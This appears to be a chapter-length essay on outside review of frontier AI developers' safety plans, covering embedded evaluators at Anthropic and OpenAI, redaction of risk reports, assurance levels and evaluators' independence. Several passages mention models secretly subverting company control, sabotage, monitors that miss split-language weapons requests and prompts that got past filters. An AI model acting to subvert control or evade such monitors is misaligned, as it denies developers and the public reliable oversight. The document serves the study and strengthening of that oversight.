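Even a complete document holds only what its writers knew and chose to include, so somebody has to test a safeguard to find out whether it works as described. In March 2026, a METR employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week project at OpenAI. According to METR's list of updates, both projects found new vulnerabilities. Someone who only read about the monitoring systems in a safety plan would probably have missed most of these vulnerabilities.

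Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that METR had begun work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. IT之家 adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to models and free computing credits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

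Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six people can't follow everything in a large company, and even employees can see a lot without knowing where the problems are. Still, an evaluator who can overhear a worry at lunch and check the underlying data that afternoon may find problems that nobody thought to write down. METR's 2025 question about training pressure led to a correction in a similar way, but more slowly and by correspondence.

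Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government and have legal powers to demand records, while METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model host Hugging Face, pointed out in October that access does not make a reviewer competent. Reviewers also need knowledge suited to the system and methods consistent enough to make results comparable, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic has separate evaluators, including SecureBio for chemical and biological weapons risks, for some subjects.

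### OpenAI's narrower assessments

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each assessor access to what its particular evaluation requires. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for several of them.

A six-person team from Apollo Research is spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. The team will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert control, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), relevant training data and test results, records from its monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers.

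METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can choose its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The fourth assessor is Transluce.

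Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall short of that pledge, but welcomes the four projects and finds the partners credible. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

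Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. If METR has every relevant record from one training run, it may learn more about that run than an evaluator with wider access but too little time. But METR can't find problems in runs it isn't allowed to examine, and OpenAI helped decide which run it could examine. A developer that cites a favourable result from such a review should therefore say which models, dates and records the reviewer had access to.

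### Government reviewers and the UK institute

Reviewers can check some claims in a safety plan only against state secrets. If a developer reports that its model gives wrong answers about nuclear weapons, most outside experts cannot lawfully confirm it, because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. Officials with clearance can judge the model's answers and tell the developer whether there is a problem, without explaining the physics.

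A government that helps the developer may set conditions on who else can look. The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested frontier models before their release. On 9 September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the story to Kelly by publication.

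METR, a private American nonprofit, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September. If the reports are right, an allied government's specialists had to wait for access to a model that METR had already tested. The model's sensitivity alone does not easily explain that wait. The order of access may have depended more on nationality and on which government asked first.

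The request concerned models rather than plans, but a reviewer who can't test a model can do little to check a risk report about it. Delaying access until after the release may be nearly as bad as refusing it. A developer that relies on government reviewers should ask in advance which foreign institutes may see the same material, and when, because Britain's institute might spot a fault that American testers miss.

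### How much confidence a review justifies

A reviewer can read every page of a plan and still have to take its figures on trust. Brundage and 47 co-authors therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. (Several of the authors work for organisations that review AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea.)

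At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

AAL-1 matches best practice in January 2026, when the proposal came out, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. It requires reviewers to see more private information, rely less on company statements and look more broadly at the organisation. METR's work at Anthropic since October seems to move towards AAL-2, while each of OpenAI's four projects covers a smaller part of the company.

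AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company. An auditor can confirm that the logs of a training run look normal, but to rule out deception they also need to know that nobody edited the logs and that the company didn't carry out another run on computers it never mentioned. Until auditors can check such things, a developer should not describe any review as proof that it has hidden nothing.

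Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. A review of a plan should likewise expire if the developer changes the monitor or trains a much stronger model. The reviewer's access needs to last long enough for someone to notice such a change.

### Questions instead of copies

For material too sensitive to hand over, Brundage and colleagues suggest two arrangements. Part of the audit team could read it on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement and report to the rest. In a newer arrangement, an AI system could read the material and give the auditors a summary or analysis, so that no outsider sees the original.

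Anthropic has tried something similar with records of how people use its models. It let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study the records through Anthropic Insights, a tool that protects users' privacy. Each group chose its own research questions, and Anthropic audited the data it shared to check that the protections had worked. The EPA's address service had done much the same for a simpler question, by telling people whether they might be in danger from an accident without telling them how to cause one.

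Suppose a sensitive appendix lists 300 prompts that got past a filter. Without seeing the prompts, a reviewer could ask how many came from a single trick, how many still worked after the filter's latest fix, and whether any concerned the spread of a virus. The answers would reveal a good deal about the filter without giving anyone a usable prompt.

The tool itself then needs checking, because the developer runs it and may have trained the model behind it. This is a particular problem if the question is whether that model can be trusted. A reviewer should be able to choose the wording of the questions and, where possible, the model that answers them. Someone can also test the tool by hiding a few known facts in the material and asking about them. A summary should not replace a human reader until the tool has passed such tests. The developer also has to limit the questions, because a person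 who asks enough precise ones could reconstruct the appendix.

### Matching passages and readers

A sensible default is to assume that each passage will be published in full, and to restrict it only as far as the reason for secrecy requires. Parts of a monitoring section might then end up at four levels of access. The public could read how the monitor works and how often it fails. Until the developer fixes the problem, only a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could see the trick that the monitor keeps missing. Two biologists could read the toxin test on site, and no outsider would get the names of the decoy files. An embedded evaluator could still confirm that the decoys exist and that staff would notice if somebody opened one.

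The developer must also decide how many people get each restricted passage. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a particular mistake and a 1% chance of leaking the text, independently of the others. The first reader adds 30 percentage points to the chance of catching the mistake, the fourth adds about 10, and the twelfth adds 0.6. The twelfth reader still adds nearly one point to the chance of a leak. Under these assumptions, if a leak and an uncaught mistake would be about equally bad, the panel should have roughly ten readers. If a leak would be ten times worse, it should have about four.

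## Redacting a plan so that its argument can still be judged

If only four people may read a passage, everyone else must judge the plan without it. A careless cut can make the rest of the argument impossible to follow, or make it look stronger than it is. To prevent this, the developer should mark each cut where it occurs, state the reason and put a summary in its place. It should then let an outsider compare the public version with the full one and say publicly whether any cuts are material. It should also set a date to reconsider each cut.

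Take the earlier example of a monitor for biological-weapons requests that mostly missed those split across several languages. The public version of its test result might read:

> In a test, the monitor caught 470 of 500 simulated attempts. [Cut 7: about one sentence. Reason: it would help a user get past the monitor. Summary: nearly all of the 30 misses shared one feature, so they were not random. An outside reviewer has read the full text. Reconsider when the retrained monitor passes the same test, or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first.]

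### What each part of the notice is for

Readers rarely notice an unmarked gap, and a general warning at the front of the document ("we have removed some sensitive details") gives them reason to doubt every page. When Anthropic redacted its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it marked each cut where it occurred. METR valued this because it let the public be fairly sure that the cuts did not affect other parts of the text.

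The mark should also give the rough length of the removed text, so that reviewers can tell whether one number or three pages are missing. An exact length can reveal too much. For example, if a black bar eight letters long follows the words "the monitor fails on requests written in", an attacker has only a few languages to try.

If the developer gives no reason for a cut, nobody can challenge it, and a cut made to avoid embarrassment can look like caution. The reason should be as specific as possible without revealing the content. A reviewer can check "would help a user get past the monitor" against the passage, but "safety" would fit almost any cut.

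A summary in place of a redacted passage lets the reader tell whether the missing text was a side remark or the main support for the conclusion. A good summary includes what a reader needs to judge the argument, without the details an attacker or rival would need. A range can often replace an exact number. The developer can usually say what an experiment tested, how many cases it covered, and the direction of the result.

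Summaries tend to be more favorable than the original. Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with its private estimate but left out its doubts. Someone who knows the full passage should consider whether the original would surprise a person who had read only the summary. If so, the developer should rewrite the summary.

The date on each redaction prevents secrecy from outlasting its reason. Rivals gain little from learning what it cost to train a model they overtook a year ago, for example, so the developer could let trade secrets become public on that date unless someone gives a new reason to withhold them. A passage about making a toxin may stay dangerous for decades, so releasing it automatically would be reckless, and its date should only trigger a review.

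### A reader who has both versions

A developer can follow all of this and still leave other cuts unmarked. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR both the original and the edited text and asked it to comment publicly on the planned cuts. METR confirmed that the public version marked the cuts accurately.

Part of this check is mechanical. A program can list every difference between the two versions, and the reviewer can confirm that each one is marked. The reviewer then has to judge whether the reasons are true and the summaries fair. The check should happen before publication, while the developer can still restore a sentence or improve a summary.

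A reviewer who compares the redacted and "full" versions of a plan can't tell whether the full version is the one the company's executives used. A developer could in principle write a tidier document for the reviewer and then redact that. An embedded evaluator could check which document the executives had when they approved the model.

The reviewer has to publish its opinion of the cuts, because a private assurance to the developer doesn't help other readers. The opinion can be very short. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed online what the published evaluation left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers who trusted METR could therefore tell that no test scores had been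 left out.

A developer can also weaken a passage without cutting it, by asking for softer wording. Jurkovic and colleagues addressed this in their review of Anthropic's August 2026 report by saying that they had made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, mostly to wording, and had changed none of their conclusions.

### METR's four criteria

In its reviews of Anthropic's two sabotage reports, METR judged the cuts by four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality.

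| Criterion | Question | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer cut, and how much? | Fairly small technical details about filtering training data, training methods, differences between models, and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons true and good enough? | Yes. Everything cut was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive | Mostly, though METR questioned two labels |
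| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness? | Yes. Publishing the details would have brought little benefit, or done harm | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the cuts affect how well a reader can judge the claims? | Only those about computing power and about how two models differed | The cut passages had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

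The material cuts in October 2025 were to a comparison between models. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same report to cover both. Some of the evidence was an estimate of effective compute, the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. A rival could use that figure to learn a good deal about how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

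METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the figure but recommended a summary. The final report therefore states that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase with METR, and gives some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. Readers still can't check the comparison themselves, but the summary is much better than a blank because they know what kind of evidence the comparison rests on and that an outsider has seen it.

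METR had smaller concerns about how Anthropic labeled two of the five redactions of March 2026. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

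The label needs to be accurate because most readers will never see the text it replaces. "Commercially sensitive" covers much more than "intellectual property", including a bad result that might put off customers, so readers should be more suspicious of it. The other correction affects how long the text should stay secret, because a company can replace a security measure.

As METR words the materiality test, a cut is material only if it bears on one of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. Taken literally, this would allow a cut that removed the only support for a claim METR accepted. METR applied a wider test in practice, since it named the computing figures as material even though it agreed with the conclusion they supported. A developer that borrows the criteria should write down the wider test. It should also add a question about how long each cut needs to last, because a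 cut can pass all four tests today and be unnecessary in a year.

### Evidence that never reached the page

A developer can avoid redacting a document by leaving the sensitive material out from the start. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of employees. The report summarised the results of these, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

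In its summary of the employee survey, for example, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", and only someone with the underlying responses could have discovered this. The summary had no blacked-out text, so a reader checking for redactions might have concluded that nothing was missing.

Private answers, such as those that settled some of METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report, create the same problem. METR said it had not examined whether each answer belonged in the report. But it marked where in its review redacted passages or private answers had shaped its opinion, so readers could see which judgements they had to take on trust.

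A simple remedy is for the developer to list every piece of evidence its conclusion depends on, and to say whether the public has all of it, a summary or nothing. Where the public has only a summary or nothing, the developer should give a reason and a date, as it would for a cut. The list only needs to include evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out the other way.

### One statement for four companies

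METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents inside four companies, so METR had to handle redactions from all four. In a redaction summary statement at the start of the report, METR said that no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise.

The companies cut more than a quick reader might infer from this. METR explained in a footnote that they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that it noted a cut only if it judged the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts.

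METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had led it to set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It also let any company leave the exercise silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

Even so, the statement is useful. METR put its name to a claim that would damage its reputation if a leak later showed it to be false, and most developers' documents contain nothing comparable. But a reader can use the statement only to judge METR's conclusions. Someone with a different question, such as which of the four companies monitors its agents best, might need the details that METR considered unimportant. METR had also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

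A count of each participant's redactions would have helped, with almost no downside. A statement such as "Company A removed eleven passages, mostly about the size of its computing clusters" reveals little, and it lets readers see whether one participant cut far more than the others, even without the company's name. METR itself wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should see.

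### A public conclusion without its best evidence

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published in November 2026, is a much harder case. In October 2025, the material redactions covered a few technical details in Anthropic's own report. This time Anthropic redacted METR's text, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation involved about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and some fifteen interviews.

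Anthropic's only stated reason was the risk of accelerating other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and notes in the text covered every cut important to its conclusions. It also warned that some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Summaries may not work for this kind of evidence.

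METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some of the evidence is public. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

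A reader can therefore judge the main figure fairly well without the missing evidence. METR's overall range is about as wide as the range from the public benchmark analysis. The two ranges reflect different kinds of uncertainty, but the comparison suggests that the hidden evidence did not settle how large the speed-up was. Anthropic also let METR use scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

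The cuts probably do more damage to the claims about causes and the future. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. These are the claims a government would most want to check before deciding whether to intervene, and a member of the public can do little except decide how far to trust METR.

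Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks METR came close to this standard in its report on the Hugging Face incident, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

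Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This is a natural reading, since METR called the missing evidence the most informative. But ambiguous evidence can be informative without all pointing the same way, so the redactions are not proof of something worse than METR reported.

Readers also have little reason to suspect that Anthropic used the redactions to flatter itself, because METR's conclusion was less comfortable for the company than Anthropic's own August report. The danger is instead that people who find an alarming conclusion inconvenient will dismiss it because they can't see the evidence.

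The best remedy would be a second reviewer who reads the same evidence and writes down a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim and expects a good reviewer to interpret such evidence correctly 70% of the time. One verdict in favour raises the reader's confidence in the claim to 70%. A second, independent verdict raises it to about 84% if it is in favour and returns it to 50% if it is against. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary for getting the report, and wants Congress to see the full version.

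Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, but it is temporary. At the pace METR describes, figures from October 2026 may be of little use to competitors within a year or two, while historians and regulators will still want to know what the company knew and when. Setting a date to release the figures would do Anthropic very little harm.

### Signs of bad redaction

Some faults are visible to anyone who has only the public version, or who can compare it with other documents:

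- **Cuts without marks.** A later leak, lawsuit or regulator's summary turns up a passage that the public version skipped without a sign. One such discovery is enough to make readers doubt every other page.
- **One reason for everything.** If forty cuts all carry the label "commercially sensitive", the developer has probably not considered them one at a time. Anthropic's single reason in November 2026 is more believable than most, because the whole assessment was about research speed, but a reason for each cut would have been easier to test.
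- **Confident adjectives where the numbers used to be.** "Our monitoring is highly effective [figure removed]" leaves the reader with the developer's opinion and nothing to judge it by. If the number has to go, so should the adjective.
- **No outsider who has seen both versions.** The developer is then the only witness to its own honesty.
- **Cuts that follow unfavourable findings.** The developer publishes the tests that its model passed and withholds those that it failed.

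The last of these is the most serious and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a plan contains 40 test results, ten of them unfavourable, and the developer cuts six, including five of the unfavourable ones. If the cuts were unrelated to the outcomes, a pattern this lopsided would occur about once in 500 times.

There may be an innocent explanation. A failed test often shows an attacker where a safeguard is weak, so even an honest developer will redact unfavorable results more often than favorable ones. A reviewer with the full text can check whether each of the five would help someone do harm or would only embarrass the developer.

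The developer can avoid most of the suspicion by writing its redaction rules before it runs the tests. For example, it might commit to always withholding the exact wording of successful attacks and publishing how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded. If the monitor then does badly, the failure rate still appears in the public version, because the developer promised to publish it before knowing what it would be.

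## Agreeing on independence and the right to publish

Anthropic could remove METR's best evidence from the November assessment because METR had agreed to allow this. A reviewer and a developer decide much of what the public will read when they sign their contract, before either knows what the reviewer will find.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give access under one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is an exception because it includes excerpts from the company's contracts. A reviewer had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it checked reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. What the reviewer learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. The contract's terms did too, so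 a reviewer who objected to a clause would have needed permission to tell the public what it was.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of review organisations that includes METR, published a letter setting out what those promises would require. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted evaluators to be free to publish their results, able to speak to the company's board, and safe from retaliation. They also wanted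 each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities and give them the same access as its own assessors.

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors four days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The word "request" leaves open what happens if the assessor refuses.

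In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cites in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

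Stan reports that Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its dealings with evaluators. Evaluators who have worked with the company before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but Anthropic reserves the right to approve newcomers' reports until the newcomers are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that reviewers may disclose any large cuts.

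Reuters' sources were anonymous, and a company's position during negotiations may be tougher than the terms it accepts. Anthropic's exception for newcomers is more worrying because the company confirmed it. Inexperienced evaluators may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct their factual errors. The public also has the least evidence about how independent a new evaluator is. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. If the exception covers Faculty, Anthropic both pays the evaluator and approves its report.

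Some analysts and former government evaluators doubted the companies' motives from the start. They said the companies seemed to be setting the terms of their own oversight as both prepared to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years. Outsiders can't settle that argument, but since November they have been able to read some of the terms, which the reviewers published.

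### Who picks and pays the reviewer

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw that any one reviewer would catch 80% of the time. A developer that commissions a single review has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it could commission four reviews in private and publish only the most favorable, the chance would rise to about 59%, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A simple safeguard is to announce every review when it begins, as OpenAI and its assessors did in November, so that people can ask why if no report appears.

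Reviewers disagree about whether to take the developer's money. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. Neither METR nor Transluce, a nonprofit that is studying OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, takes a fee. OpenAI covers only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to become a well-established industry. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues favour regulating the whole market for assessments.

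| Source of pressure | Apollo Research's rules for itself | What Brundage and colleagues propose for all auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The fee | Market rate, never dependent on the outcome | Urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |
| Other money | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships |
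| Staff with a stake | Anyone with a financial interest in the company stays out of that evaluation | Cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors, in both directions |
| Hope of the next contract | No published rule | Standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to solve. A fixed fee removes the incentive to please the developer in order to get paid for the current evaluation, but a firm that lives on such fees may still worry about being hired again. Refusing payment only partly solves this, since an unpaid evaluator also needs the developer to invite it back. Apollo's rules are sensible, but Apollo enforces them on itself.

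A reviewer can also have a stake that neither column clearly covers. Mowshowitz mentions a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose owners might sell it to the developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it reviews the plans unpaid. The contract should require both sides to disclose any acquisition talks.

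Developers also want a say in which individuals get access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. That is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. But a company could use this screening to keep out its critics, so the reviewer should be free to report how many people the company rejected and on which of those grounds.

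### Who sets the questions

Apollo Research proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. OpenAI similarly defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and says the claim should include its assumptions and limits. A review that tests specific claims has a clear question to answer, and a developer will find it hard to present a failure as a success.

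The weakness is that a developer may never make the claim that most needs checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own criteria and change an audit's scope as problems emerge. METR's 2025 discovery about training pressure supports this, because it came from a list of assumptions METR wrote itself. A contract could have the developer supply the claims but reserve perhaps a quarter of the reviewer's time for questions the developer has not approved.

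The scope of a review can shrink even after both sides have agreed on the questions. Apollo started with four claims about whether OpenAI's models might subvert control. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach an answer. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

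The two sides disagreed about the scope less than three weeks after announcing the project. For each question, the contract should list the models, dates and records the reviewer needs, so both sides can see before they sign whether it can be answered.

Transluce has a useful clause with OpenAI for access needs that nobody anticipated. Transluce can request more access at any time, and it can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI makes the final decision. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, so any refusal will be public.

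Reviewers also have information to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, a reviewer may need the developer's training data to judge a test result, while the developer may want to see the reviewer's test questions to check that they are fair. If the developer sees the questions, the contract should forbid it from training models on them.

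### Who may answer them

Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

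OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI also has a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally. Under the terms Apollo published, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

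This rule makes sense because an engineer talking over lunch may be guessing, or may know about only one of several monitoring systems, and publishing the remark would turn it into an accusation. Asking for a formal statement makes someone at the company check the facts and take responsibility for them. Apollo can also treat a remark as a lead. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo can look for the gap in the records and publish what it finds.

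The rule works badly when Apollo can't access the records or when the employee contradicts the company. METR planned its interviews in 2025 as a check on Anthropic's official answers. That check would have been much weaker if Anthropic had needed to confirm what its employees said. A request for attestation can also expose the employee who spoke, especially if only five people knew about the problem and Apollo had met one of them.

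So the contract should let any employee speak to the reviewer without telling a manager. The reviewer could keep the attestation rule for statements it wants to publish, but submit several attestation requests together so that none can be traced to a single source. If the company refuses to attest, the reviewer should be able to publish the subject of the refused statement ("whether monitoring was continuous in August") without its content.

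### What the developer may cut

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies how outside evaluators' findings reached the public. The answer options included letting evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model was released, or only after a company review that could lead to redactions. In other options, the company published the report itself or promised in advance to publish an independently written report in full. A company makes that promise before it knows whether the report will be favorable.

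Apollo's terms fall between these extremes. It will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, each with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the project.

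These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, under which the contract itself was confidential. But the ban on removing unfavourable findings is weaker than it sounds, because most unfavourable evidence from inside a company is also confidential. If Apollo found that a monitor had missed 40 attempts at sabotage, OpenAI could fairly describe the figure as non-public, and nobody could prove that OpenAI had objected for another reason. Apollo's main protection is therefore its right to explain the cuts, which would still let it write that the monitor missed enough attempts to change Apollo's conclusion.

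Transluce has similar rights, except that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside management will see it. The public report will cover only released models, so it could be reassuring even if the most worrying result concerns an internal model.

Delaying publication is often better than banning it. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before publication, which makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use. The PHP embargo showed that people use such time well when they have a deadline. A contract might allow 30 days, with one 30-day extension if the developer can show the reviewer a repair in progress. It should not allow any delay for findings that no repair would make safer to publish, such as the discovery that the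 company broke its own policy.

### Limits on working for rivals

The companies told evaluators that people working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to competitors, Reuters reported. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

The worry is reasonable, because even an honest evaluator who has learned a cheaper training method at one company can't forget it while advising another, and may reveal it by asking a pointed question. Developers already accept a similar risk with their own staff, who can leave for a rival, but employees rarely work for two competitors at the same time.

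Barring individuals from working with more than one developer at the same time would deal with most of this. Barring whole organisations would do much more damage. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups have its experience, so each developer that signed up an evaluator would take it away from the others, and nobody could compare the companies from the inside. An organisation can instead send a separate team to each developer and keep each team's information from the other, as METR already does with unreleased models.

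Long cooling-off periods can also make evaluators less independent. Suppose an evaluator spends four months at one company and must then wait six months before working at a rival. During those six months, the only frontier developer that can employ them is the one they have just reviewed. They would become more dependent on it, which is the opposite of what Brundage and colleagues intended. A wait of a month or two, with other work in between, would protect a secret for less time but leave the evaluator less dependent on the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

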